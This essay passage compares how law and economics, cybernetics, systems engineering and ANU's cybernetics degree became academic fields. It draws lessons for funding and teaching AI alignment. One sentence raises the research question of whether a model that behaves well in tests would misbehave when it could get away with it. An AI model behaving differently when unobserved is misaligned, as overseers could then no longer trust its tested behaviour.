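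Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured the course's effect by comparing each judge's decisions before and after attending with those of colleagues who attended in other years. The design is reasonable because places went to whoever applied first and courts assign cases largely at random.

- In the first years after the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect later died out.
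- They became 16–17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment.
- Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, although the course did not emphasise criminal law.
- Appeal judges used no more statistical language than before, and possibly less.

The result on regulation is less certain than its size suggests. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting before they took the course, and Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that some judges were becoming more conservative anyway. The study also leaves out judges who never attended, so a funder cannot learn from it how people who dislike the idea would respond.

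Even so, two weeks seems enough to give experienced professionals a new way of looking at their cases. Robert Carter, a judge who considered himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views", told Butler that his opinions had not changed, but that he had learned to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Technique is harder to teach this quickly. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but the judges' written opinions show no sign that they later used such methods. Ash and colleagues do mention an earlier finding that trained judges had fewer antitrust decisions appealed, which may reflect a gain in skill.

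### Fellows, centres and one large donor

Manne thought that two or three days of economics would do judges more harm than good. For deeper training he set up the Olin Fellowships, which paid for people with a background in economics to take a law degree. Muehlhauser reports that 16 of the 33 fellows got academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is a high rate, but the fellows were able people trained in two subjects, and some would have become professors without a fellowship. Butler was a fellow and later worked for Manne, until he resigned in anger.

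The fellowships were named after the John M. Olin Foundation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, the foundation made its first grant to Manne's centre in 1974 and had spent over $68 million on the field by the time it closed in 2005. In the 1980s it began to pay for programmes and centres at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. The foundation had little control over how these schools used the money, but an internal memo from 2000 praising its Yale programme reported that 61 former fellows were professors at American law schools.

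Olin spent about a tenth of what Whitaker did, partly because lawyers mostly need books rather than the laboratories engineers need. Manne's approach was also cheap because law schools and courts already paid the salaries of the people he taught.

Some of Manne's money came from companies with an interest in the outcome. He once asked eleven corporations for $10,000 each, in a pitch that emphasized antitrust, and ten paid within weeks. After the Washington Post reported in 1980 on corporate funding of the seminars, a judicial ethics committee ruled that judges could accept trips to them unless a sponsor was involved in litigation, or likely to be, and the seminar covered related matters.

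### Who pays for alignment posts

In 2026, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own alignment researchers. Foundations, including Coefficient Giving, fund non-profit groups and academics, and governments employ some researchers at institutes that test AI models. Permanent university posts are scarce because alignment has few departments that could offer them.

Companies can hire faster than universities, and their staff can study models that outsiders cannot see. But a company can close a team when its priorities change, and it has a stake in what the team finds. The judges' ethics rule suggests that a developer could pay for a summer school on alignment without much harm, but should not pay the salaries of the outside experts who evaluate its next model.

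Relying on a few foundations carries a different risk, that one of them will stop paying. Biomedical engineering could depend heavily on one donor because Whitaker funded it for thirty years. If a foundation that paid for many alignment posts stopped after three years, those posts would probably all disappear at about the same time, much as cybernetics suffered when it lost its military funding. Sharing the cost of a post with a university gives some protection, because the university then has a reason to keep it.

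A fixed closing date worked for Whitaker under favourable conditions. The committee chose to close fifteen years in advance, students wanted the degree, and a federal institute with a much larger budget opened before Whitaker closed. An alignment foundation could set a closing date without having any of these advantages. Spending quickly might still be right if the most important research has to happen within a few years, but new departments would be a slow way to produce it, since Boston University needed five years to complete its expansion and a doctoral student needs several more.

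Retraining is faster, but a two-week course would mostly teach a computer scientist the vocabulary of alignment. George Mason University's law school, which Manne ran from 1986, retrained two of its established professors more thoroughly. It paid for them to study economics at graduate level while teaching half their usual load, and both were completing doctorates by 1993. A foundation could offer the same terms to professors of computer security or statistics, who already have permanent posts and could start supervising alignment students before a new department had hired anyone.

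## Why cybernetics spread its ideas but did not last as a discipline

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the late 1940s it had famous founders, a widely discussed book and a foundation that paid for its meetings, and the American armed forces later paid for much of its research. But American universities set up only a few programmes in it, and *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) reports that these usually closed when their founders retired or died. Meanwhile, engineers, computer scientists and family therapists kept using its ideas, mostly under other names.

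### Feedback in thermostats and hands

The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the field's name in *Cybernetics* (1948), from the Greek word for steersman. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and uses the measurement to correct itself. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a 17-degree room turns the heating on, then turns it off when the room reaches 20. If someone then opens a window and the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the heating back on, although it has no information about the window. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the error.

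Engineers like negative feedback because it can keep a machine's output nearly constant when its load changes, as some algebra from Wiener's book shows. If a motor multiplies its input by A, and a share λ of its output is subtracted from the command X, the motor receives Y = X − λAY. Solving for Y gives X/(1 + λA), so the motor's output is AX/(1 + λA). If λ is 1 and A is 100, the output is 0.990 of the command. If a heavy load cuts A by half, to 50, the output only drops to 0.980 of the command.

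Feedback can also go wrong. A heater that reacts too strongly or too late will overshoot 20 degrees, then undershoot, and the swings may grow. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as feedback. He and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot in the same way when they reach for a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that some do. The condition, called purpose tremor, often follows an injury to the cerebellum.

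Wiener and Rosenblueth believed that the most fruitful areas for science were in the "no-man's land" between established fields. They dreamed of an institute where each specialist would know the neighbouring subjects well enough to criticise an experiment in them. Hardly anyone else was looking for a general theory of guns, thermostats and nerves, whereas medical ethics, though also neglected, had doctors and officials who wanted their questions answered.

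### Ten meetings and four traditions

Wiener and Rosenblueth did not get their institute, but between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences on cybernetics in New York, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. The participants included the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Umpleby's *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* describes conflict and hurt feelings throughout the first five meetings, which left no proceedings. McCulloch concluded that scientists need to be addressed as lay people outside their own fields. Later meetings were not always gentler. When the psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented a model of homeostasis, the way a body keeps itself stable, Bigelow said it might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

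Mead had hoped for a common language in which people from different disciplines could do research together. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said in 1968. Umpleby, who earned his doctorate at Illinois and later led the American Society for Cybernetics, counts roughly four traditions within cybernetics.

| Early figures | What their work became | Where it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, John von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Computing and AI societies |
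| Norbert Wiener | Control engineering, within electrical engineering | The main professional body for electrical engineers |
| Warren McCulloch | "Second-order" cybernetics, which includes the observer in what it studies | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Gregory Bateson, Margaret Mead | Work on social systems and family therapy | The same society and a group of sociologists |

Computer science and electrical engineering had departments, degrees and employers. McCulloch's successors had little besides the society.

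The family tree probably overstates how directly AI descends from cybernetics. John McCarthy organised the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI under that name. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its emphasis on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He also insists that the founders of AI had quite different approaches from Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch, although he reports that one founder, Marvin Minsky, acknowledged McCulloch's influence.

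Part of the disagreement was practical. A researcher who wanted an intelligent machine could write a program or build a network that would organise itself by learning. Umpleby says that nobody in 1956 knew how to build such a network, so the people who went into AI chose programs. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, has since made the learning approach work, but by then students were learning about it in computer science departments.

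### The Biological Computer Laboratory

The Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois was the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s. Heinz von Foerster, a professor of electrical engineering who had edited the Macy proceedings, opened it on 1 January 1958. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists 25 grants to the laboratory, 17 of them from the armed forces, including 15 from the Air Force.

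The grants funded a good deal of original research. One machine, the numa-rete, used simple circuits that all worked at once to count irregular objects placed on its photocells. Hutchinson's *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world* describes it as one of the earliest parallel computers. Ashby moved from England to join the laboratory. Just over a hundred people contributed to its publications, on subjects from white blood cells to music.

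But von Foerster did not set up a way to train successors. For its first ten years the laboratory did almost no teaching. Students earned money working on research projects but had no curriculum in cybernetics. Von Foerster was also very hard to replace. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who worked there, recalled that von Foerster could understand every group in the laboratory, but that the groups could not all understand one another.

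Teaching began in earnest in 1968, when students asked for a course on how people and machines solve problems. Seventy enrolled, and they produced an irreverent guide to the university. Parents' groups objected that the guide was obscene and dealt with drug use, and von Foerster had to defend it at a hearing. Later classes were also popular, and one produced a 523-page anthology, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, that other universities later used. But a popular seminar does not give a department a reason to hire another cybernetician, as a required course might have.

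### Losing the Air Force

The usual explanation for the laboratory's end is the Mansfield Amendment. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War protests, and it limited military research money to projects with a direct military use. Von Foerster said his work on cognition had no such use.

Müller later revised this account in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* after reading the von Foersters' letters. He dates the decline from 1970, when the Air Force dissolved the office that had funded much of the research and pushed out the two officials who ran it, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson. A colleague in Georgia had heard that his contract with the same office would be renewed with more money, but in January he learned by telegram that there was no money. That summer von Foerster went to Washington nearly every second week to look for a new sponsor.

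The laboratory lost its funding in stages. Müller lists an Air Force grant that supported one of von Foerster's projects until September 1972, but by that August the laboratory had only one assistant, and von Foerster was paying her and all the other expenses himself. The university had always covered only a fraction of the costs. Von Foerster asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years to develop a computer system that would help citizens solve social problems, and it declined. One reviewer from this period called a proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The laboratory's last grant came from a small Californian foundation and paid for the anthology.

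Sources give closing dates from 1974 to 1976 because the laboratory wound down in stages. Its last grant ended in August 1974. Von Foerster decided to retire that summer, while he still had twelve graduate students to look after. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) dates the closure to the summer of 1975. That July, his wife, Mai, was urging him to simply tell correspondents that the laboratory was closed. Müller's earlier history puts the full closure, which included the remaining doctoral students, two years after von Foerster sought retirement. Prutzer's *Three Timelines of the BCL* (2017) dates the formal closure to 1975/76. Ten years later, a visiting researcher found nobody at the university who remembered the laboratory.

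### Weighing the explanations

The loss of military money explains when the laboratory closed better than it explains why the field had so little other support. AI researchers also depended on the Defense Department. McCarthy credits much of their good fortune to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who agreed to run the department's new office for computing research and had a new budget for it. Prutzer notes that AI met the Mansfield Amendment's test of military relevance, while von Foerster's theoretical work did not. Biomedical engineering also lost its largest donor, but by then universities were paying its professors.

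Umpleby emphasises that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. He cites Eric Dent's finding that the systems sciences, including cybernetics, broke with older science in eight ways, such as studying circular causes or including the observer, and that each subfield chose a different combination. This probably made it harder to write a curriculum. But disagreement alone cannot explain why cybernetics did not become a discipline, because bioethicists never agreed on a single framework either, and Schramm thinks cybernetics did have a programmatic core.

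Competition from AI and computer science seems more important. Hutchinson writes that cybernetics was already dissolving by 1970 as money went to fields that put its insights to more immediate use. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (1992), written by two sympathisers, blames cyberneticians for stubbornly pursuing general theories while researchers in newer fields worked on particular applications. A student who wanted to build a speech recogniser had little reason to wait for a general theory.

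Umpleby also blames American education. He argues that Europeans study philosophy at school, so they were readier for a science of how an observer comes to know anything. That might help explain why second-order cybernetics did better in Europe, but not why so many American engineers had left the field before von Foerster introduced the term in 1974.

The American Society for Cybernetics also struggled. Officials and businesspeople in Washington founded it in 1964, partly because they feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union. It lost control of its journal, and a rival organisation appeared. According to Umpleby's *ASC History*, nobody held a cybernetics conference in the United States between 1974 and 1980. In 1987, members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and membership, which had usually been below 400, fell to about 100. The decision drove away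 people the society could have kept, but it came more than a decade after the Illinois laboratory closed.

The best single explanation is probably that people stayed in their home disciplines. A physiologist could attend every Macy meeting and still depend on other physiologists for promotion. More cybernetics degrees would not have been enough, because the few programmes that existed also closed. Those programmes needed someone outside them, such as an employer or another department, to object when the founder retired and nobody took over.

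### Places that kept the name

The engineer Jens Glad Balchen founded a laboratory for automatic control in Trondheim, Norway, in 1954. NTNU's *The history of the Department of Engineering Cybernetics* records that it became the Department of Control Engineering in 1963 and took its present name in 1972. Balchen died in 2009 and the department still trains engineers, so it passes the survival test.

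Teaching started almost immediately. The department's anniversary book, NTNU's *ITK-50 år* (2004), lists student theses from 1955 and doctorates from 1961. The subject is also much narrower than von Foerster's. NTNU's *Department of Engineering Cybernetics* describes it as the study and automatic control of systems such as robots, ships, aircraft and process plants. According to *The Department of Engineering Cybernetics at NTNU* (Johansen and Hovd, 2009), the department aims to be recognized among Europe's best universities in control engineering. In 2012 an international committee evaluated 53 Norwegian research groups in information technology, and the department was one of three to get the top grade, according to NTNU's *About the Department*.

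Trondheim is therefore only a partial counterexample. It used the name "cybernetics", which Americans were abandoning, for Wiener's tradition, which survived in America as control engineering. Companies that build ships or run chemical plants need people who can design a stable controller, whatever their degree is called. The University of Reading in England also taught cybernetics for decades in close connection with control engineering and robotics, and later moved it into a broader school of systems engineering.

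Some Soviet officials and scientists thought cybernetics would give them the theory they needed to run a planned economy, and the government funded it generously. The Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, which grew out of a computing centre, had permanent staff under the Academy of Sciences and has outlasted the Soviet Union. The American response to the supposed Soviet lead in cybernetics included a society and a grant to start its journal, but neither provided many careers.

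The places that kept the name "cybernetics" were quite different, but each had a long-term employer and a practical task, such as controlling machinery or building computers. Illinois, by contrast, had brilliant visitors and short grants. More recently, the Australian National University founded a School of Cybernetics.

### Whether absorption counts as success

American cybernetics did not survive as a discipline, and historians disagree only about how completely it failed. Umpleby reports that the historian Ronald Kline dates its end to 1975. European researchers replied to Kline in 2016 with a special issue on second-order cybernetics, and Umpleby points to steady growth in societies and journals, mainly in Europe.

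Cybernetics looks much more successful if the aim was to spread useful ideas. Control engineers use feedback every day, and von Foerster's later work found readers among family therapists and the followers of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. But cybernetics should not get all the credit, because engineers would have kept using feedback without the Macy Foundation's meetings. Wiener himself traces the theory of feedback to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on steam-engine governors, and he cites a 1946 engineering textbook on control.

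Absorption also has drawbacks. Umpleby says that without degree programmes, people keep reinventing the key ideas. His example is the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, whose writers rarely refer to earlier work in cybernetics. Researchers in each field also take only the ideas they can use. Electrical engineers, for example, had no particular reason to continue McCulloch's research on how a brain comes to have ideas.

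### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Other fields readily took ideas from cybernetics. By contrast, scientists in neighbouring fields organised to keep out cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the two slow-growing fields that Muehlhauser studied. Cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s.

The researchers in neighbouring fields were chemists and cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures. Many of them disliked the advocates' dismissive tone and seem to have resented that speculative ideas got more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity was bringing in large sums of money.

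A history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin describes what cryobiologists did next:

- They repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue.
- They passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion in professional societies, or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to keep new ones out.
- They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own.
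- They urged the California board that regulates funeral directors to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

Darwin was on one side of this dispute, and Muehlhauser warns that the account may be biased. The founder of nanotechnology, Eric Drexler, was also largely excluded when the United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to that work.

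Muehlhauser may still be right to doubt that the hostility made much difference, because a chemist who thought Drexler's atom-placing machines were impossible would have had reason to oppose funding them even if Drexler had always been polite.

Von Foerster, at the Illinois laboratory, also courted publicity, and he and a student demonstrated the numa-rete on national television. The machine already worked by then, and no campaign by scientists in neighbouring fields followed. This is only one example, but it suggests that publicity does more harm when advocates have nothing yet to demonstrate.

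### Alignment's relations with machine learning

Alignment began with some of the same disadvantages as cryonics. In the early 2000s a few people outside universities were warning about very capable AI, mostly online. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience when there was still little technical work. Many machine-learning researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

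"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) helped because machine-learning researchers wrote it about faults that their colleagues could recognise, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Alignment researchers now publish at the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where a reviewer with no interest in alignment can still reject a paper for a weak baseline. They also post a lot of work on company websites and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, where it appears faster but the readers are mostly other alignment researchers.

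The field still has prominent critics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long dismissed fears that AI will take over, though Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, take them seriously. Researchers in AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI systems are already harming. A better experiment might answer LeCun's objection but not Gebru's, because she disagrees about which harms deserve the effort.

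Developers have nevertheless absorbed some alignment research into their ordinary work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. They trained a model to predict which clip a person would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for training the robot. With about 900 comparisons, the robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. Developers later used the same method to train language models to follow instructions, and it became a standard step in building chatbots.

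This method spread quickly because it made products better. It is less obvious who would pay for answers to other alignment questions, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it could get away with misbehaving. Developers do pay for research on such questions, but they would notice a lack of it much later than they would notice a chatbot that ignores instructions.

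## How a curriculum is written, with and without an existing practice

Anyone setting up a degree has to decide what its graduates should be able to do. Von Foerster's cybernetics laboratory hardly taught for ten years, so it didn't have to decide. Where the work already exists, curriculum writers can ask the people who do it, and systems engineers wrote their curriculum this way. The Australian National University (ANU) had nobody to ask when it set out in 2017 to create a new branch of engineering for AI, so it recruited students and worked out the curriculum with them. Alignment has practitioners to ask, but their methods change every few months.

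### What a systems engineer does

Systems engineers make sure that parts designed by different teams work together and that the finished product meets the customer's need. For example, suppose an ambulance service wants a drone that can bring a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest before the ambulance arrives.

The systems engineer first turns this need into a testable requirement: the defibrillator must reach the ground anywhere within 4 kilometres no more than 300 seconds after the call. She then allots 60 of those seconds to the dispatcher, 20 to take-off and 20 to lowering the device on a cable, which leaves 200 for the flight. The drone must therefore cover 20 metres of ground a second. To do this against a headwind of 5 metres a second, it must fly at 25 metres a second through the air, and the motor team designs for that speed.

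Months later, the hangar team finds that its door opens 20 seconds more slowly than planned. Only 180 seconds remain for the flight, so the drone would need an airspeed of about 27 metres a second, with stronger motors and a heavier battery. The systems engineer gets the cost of a faster door from the hangar team and the cost of a faster drone from the motor team. After comparing them, the engineer chooses one option and changes the written requirements so that every team works from the same figures.

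Testing goes from the parts to the whole. Engineers run the motors on a bench, fly the assembled drone in wind, and then time a full delivery from a practice call until the defibrillator reaches the ground. These tests are verification, which checks a product against its requirements. Validation checks it against the original need. If the drone arrives in 290 seconds but bystanders are afraid to unhook the defibrillator, it passes verification but fails validation.

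### Practice first, then a textbook

INCOSE's *History of SE*, from the field's international professional society, traces the term "systems engineering" to Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1940s. Cloutier and Pennotti's *A Brief History of Systems Engineering* gives its first known use as a 1950 talk by Mervin Kelly, a senior executive there. By 1950, systems engineering had its own organisation at Bell, on the same level as research. Its engineers decided which new telephone systems to develop, set their technical and economic objectives, and tried to make sure that existing knowledge was enough to build them.

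Missiles made the job more prominent. Aircraft manufacturers had usually coordinated their own subcontractors, but in the mid-1950s the Air Force needed the Atlas intercontinental missile quickly. *Bodies, Ideas, and Dynamics* (Mindell, 2002) describes how coordination became the hardest part of the project, so the manufacturers lost their central role to engineers who understood control and management. Two of these engineers, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, started a company that oversaw the contractors and the schedule with the Air Force. NASA later used these methods for the Apollo moon landings.

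The systems approach worked best when the goal was clear and technical. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments and contractors tried it on urban poverty, education and health care, with mixed results. Ramo and Wooldridge's company often dropped the approach soon after starting such projects. Poverty programmes and most alignment projects have no generally accepted numerical target comparable to the requirement that a drone arrive within 300 seconds.

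Systems engineering was taught before it had a general theory. According to Arthur Hall of Bell Labs, the first attempt to teach it was a course his colleague Gilman gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1950. In 1956 Kenneth Schlager of General Motors wrote that there was no commonly agreed definition of systems engineering, though companies were already setting up groups for it. The first textbook, by Harry Goode and Robert Machol, came out in 1957 and, in its own words, "develops no general theory". It presented practical experience alongside tools from other subjects, such as probability, computer simulation, feedback control and economics. Cybernetics, by contrast, had an ambitious theory but few employers.

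The mathematician Wayne Wymore founded the first academic department of systems engineering at the University of Arizona. *UA Systems Engineering Pioneer Dies at 84* (University of Arizona, 2011) dates it to 1960, but Valerdi's *Welcome From Department Head* gives 1961. The department grew out of a degree in engineering mathematics. That degree's only graduate in 1960, Herb Burton, became an executive at Bell Labs, according to *Systems and Industrial Engineering Department Presents First Alumni Award* (University of Arizona, 2016). Wymore died in 2011, and the department still offers bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, so it passes the survival test.

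The Air Force published the first formal systems engineering process in July 1969, the month of the first moon landing. The professional society now called INCOSE came two decades later. Cloutier and Pennotti attribute its founding to a need for formally trained systems engineers, which companies and universities began meeting to discuss in 1989. INCOSE published the first version of its handbook in 1997.

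### How 76 authors wrote a reference curriculum

By 2009 American universities offered more than a hundred programmes in systems engineering, alone or combined with other subjects, but the field had no agreed body of knowledge. The US Department of Defense, which employs many systems engineers, paid for a three-year project to write one, along with a model curriculum for a master's degree. Art Pyster of Stevens Institute of Technology led the project, with Dave Olwell as his deputy.

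Pyster had just finished a similar curriculum for software engineering, with 42 authors, 115 reviewers and three rounds of comments. Software engineers already had a body of knowledge to build on, but systems engineers had to write theirs at the same time as the curriculum. The systems engineering project followed the same method, and by 2012 it had 76 authors from 11 countries and 179 reviewers. The team released incomplete versions 0.25 and 0.5 and revised them after outside comments before publishing version 1.0.

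They published the body of knowledge as a wiki, the *Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SEBoK), and the curriculum as a separate document, the *Graduate Reference Curriculum for Systems Engineering* (GRCSE). Slides from INCOSE list the curriculum's main parts:

- **Entrance expectations.** Students should arrive with a technical degree and about two years of relevant work experience.
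- **Outcomes.** These are the things a student should achieve by graduation.
- **Architecture.** The authors recommend a structure that leaves room for each university's own material and for electives, alongside the core.
- **Core body of knowledge.** All students should master this material, and the authors say how thoroughly they need to learn each topic, from being able to explain it to being able to apply it.

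The *Graduate Reference Curriculum for Systems Engineering* (GRCSE) does not prescribe particular courses, and universities were expected to adopt only some of its recommendations. It asks readers not to use it to score or accredit programmes, and it avoids the phrase "GRCSE-compliant". A university can still use it to check its own degree. Smith (2013) did this for the University of Texas at El Paso in *A four-year experience with the graduate curriculum for Systems Engineering at UTEP*.

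This flexibility probably made agreement easier. A department that teaches satellite design and one that teaches hospital logistics could both follow the recommendations without dropping their specialties. But graduates of different programmes that follow the recommendations may have quite different skills.

Keeping the curriculum up to date has been harder than writing it. Version 1.1 appeared in 2015, and MacCarthy (2019) reports in *SE Education in the US* that work on a revision began in 2018. But SEBoK's *Graduate Reference Curriculum for Systems Engineering (GRCSE™)* still cited the 2015 version in November 2025, when the wiki itself had reached version 2.13. The wiki is easier to update because an editor can correct one article at a time, without persuading people to agree again on a core curriculum.

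### A first degree, or experience first

The curriculum was for graduate students, which left open whether undergraduates should study systems engineering at all. The usual objection is that nobody can coordinate specialists without first having been one. In April 2010, more than 60 people from universities, companies and government met at the US Air Force Academy to discuss undergraduate degrees. *Undergraduate Systems Engineering Programs in the US* (Gelosh and Pyster, 2010) reports their conclusions and gives counts of American programmes.

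| Type of programme | 1999 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's in systems engineering alone | 10 | 11 |
| Bachelor's combined with another branch of engineering | 9 | 44 |
| Graduate, systems engineering alone | 13 | 45 |
| Graduate, combined with another branch | 26 | 65 |

Universities were opening graduate programmes in systems engineering but almost no new undergraduate degrees in it alone. Gelosh and Pyster suggest that undergraduates, who mostly lack work experience, may learn it best alongside another branch of engineering.

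The growth in combined degrees is less impressive than it looks. Of the 44 bachelor's programmes in 2009, 18 paired systems engineering with biological engineering, and a degree called "biological systems engineering" may be mostly about engineering biological systems. Gelosh and Pyster warn about this ambiguity, and they knew of no study of what the combined programmes taught. Even degrees in systems engineering alone usually required a specialism, such as electrical engineering or finance.

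The workshop found that companies routinely hired engineers with other degrees and trained them as systems engineers on the job. They hired far fewer people with a first degree in systems engineering. The two groups differed most in the first two years after graduation, and differed little after four years of work.

This was only the impression of people at a workshop, and Gelosh and Pyster recommended research to compare how the two groups performed. If the impression is right, the degree lets people start useful work sooner but does not make them better systems engineers in the long run. An employer short of staff might still find that worth paying for.

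In *SE Education*, INCOSE suggests that a student finishing high school who is strong in mathematics and keen on a traditional branch of engineering should probably take a degree in that branch, then work, then take a master's in systems engineering. But it adds that many people since the 1960s have built good careers on a first degree in systems engineering. It similarly advises people who already have a bachelor's degree to get some experience first, but acknowledges that some do well without it.

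### Teaching a branch of engineering into existence

Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist and vice president at the chip maker Intel, founded the 3A Institute at ANU in September 2017 with Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Bell and Euchner describe its mission as creating a new branch of engineering to take "AI-enabled cyber-physical systems" to scale safely, sustainably and responsibly. Cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars, use computers to sense and act on the physical world.

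The three As stood for autonomy, agency and assurance. ANU School of Cybernetics applies them to a self-driving car. Besides solving the technical problem of making the car brake, someone has to ask whether it should be autonomous at all, how much it may decide without a person, and how its makers can reassure the public that it is safe. The institute later added questions about interfaces, measures of success and the intent behind a system.

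Bell's team had planned to research case studies for three years before opening a master's degree. At the start of 2018 she told them to start teaching much sooner, because she expected the world to have changed a great deal by 2021. Katherine Daniell, a professor at the institute, gives another reason in *Building a new branch of engineering*. She thought that no single existing discipline could produce the new one. Staff taught from fields as different as anthropology, computer science and law, and she expected students to make the connections between them. She compared the result to a cake, in which the ingredients can no longer be separated.

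ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020) describes the program's first year. The institute gave scholarships to 16 people, with help from Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank. It considered credentials, but also whether applicants could tolerate uncertainty and work with people very unlike themselves. From February to November 2019, the students learned some programming and electronics, built their own cyber-physical systems, and studied systems that companies were already using. Each student finished with a project for an industry or research partner.

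While the course was running, the staff changed its content and how they taught it, based on students' comments in video diaries, surveys and review workshops. They also turned some material into short courses, which they tried out in large Australian companies. In 2020 they admitted students from more countries, then had to move everything online a few weeks into the year because of the pandemic.

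Revising a course this often is sensible when nobody knows what belongs in it. But students can say only whether a class was interesting or clear. They have not yet tried to make an AI system safer, so they cannot say whether the class will help them do it. Bell Labs and the missile contractors got harsher feedback. A partner company might have given the institute similar feedback by reporting which graduates did better work than its other engineers, but the institute mentions only that partners suggested ideas and explained what they needed.

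### From the 3A Institute to the School of Cybernetics

In 2021 the institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics, and the degree became its flagship. The new name connected the project to an older field, but it also made the original aim less prominent. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, the guide for people applying to start in 2027, promises "cybernetic practitioners" and describes courses with these weights:

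| Course | Units | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems | 12 | How technologies work and what questions they raise for society |
| Cybernetic Practice | 12 | Case studies, including the institute's original questions |
| Building Cyber-Physical Systems | 24 | Laboratory projects |
| Professional Experience | 0 | A placement of 140 hours, assessed by a journal that students pass or fail |

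Half the credit in ANU's master's degree is for building things, although applicants need no coding experience. The large final project has moved to an optional 18-month version of the degree. ANU has also registered the master's as a research project, with the students as co-investigators.

Bell stopped directing the school when she became ANU's vice-chancellor in January 2024. She resigned as vice-chancellor in September 2025, and Daniell was by then the school's interim director. ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) reports that the degree passed a review in 2025 and was approved for another five years. One review comment was "Absolutely exemplary", though the school chose which comments to publish. The first doctoral students submitted their theses that year, and two passed.

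The degree has therefore outlasted its founder's time as director, unlike most of the American cybernetics programmes. It is still small, with at most 20 new students a year, and expensive. In 2027 the school expects to charge Australians about A$40,000 and international students about A$58,000, with some scholarships available.

### Whether a new branch of engineering resulted

The school no longer seems to insist that it did. In its guide, the school answers the question of whether the master's is a science or an engineering degree by calling it "a degree in the field of cybernetics". Only ANU accredits the degree. One of the scholarships carries the name of Australia's professional society for engineers, which suggests some goodwill from the profession.

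Graduates' jobs are weak evidence. The school reports that its alumni have gone on to doctorates or to senior roles in digital technology, data and AI in governments, non-profits and companies, but it does not say how many took each route. Some returned to their previous employers. Applicants also need a record of intellectual leadership in their own field, so many of them might have reached senior posts without the degree. Stronger evidence would be employers advertising for people with this training, as they do for systems engineers.

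Adoption elsewhere looks worse. The ANU School of Cybernetics describes its master's on its current degree page as the only one in applied cybernetics in the world. If so, no other university has copied the degree under that name since 2019, though some could be teaching similar material under another name.

It may also be too early to judge. In 1961 Arizona was the only university with a department of systems engineering, and 29 American universities had programmes by 1999. But companies had groups of systems engineers before Arizona had a department, and its graduates could apply to join them. ANU's graduates have mostly had to find a use for their training in existing jobs with other names. Daniell allowed in her article that the experiment might turn out to be "just another turn of system science", and so far that description fits better than a new branch of engineering, though the programme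 may still be a very good interdisciplinary degree.

### What alignment courses teach in 2026

Newcomers to alignment can choose between textbooks, discussion groups and practical courses. AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals was an early and influential course. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* credits the course's content to a single researcher, Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI and had worked at DeepMind. Participants discussed readings with a knowledgeable facilitator and finished with a project.

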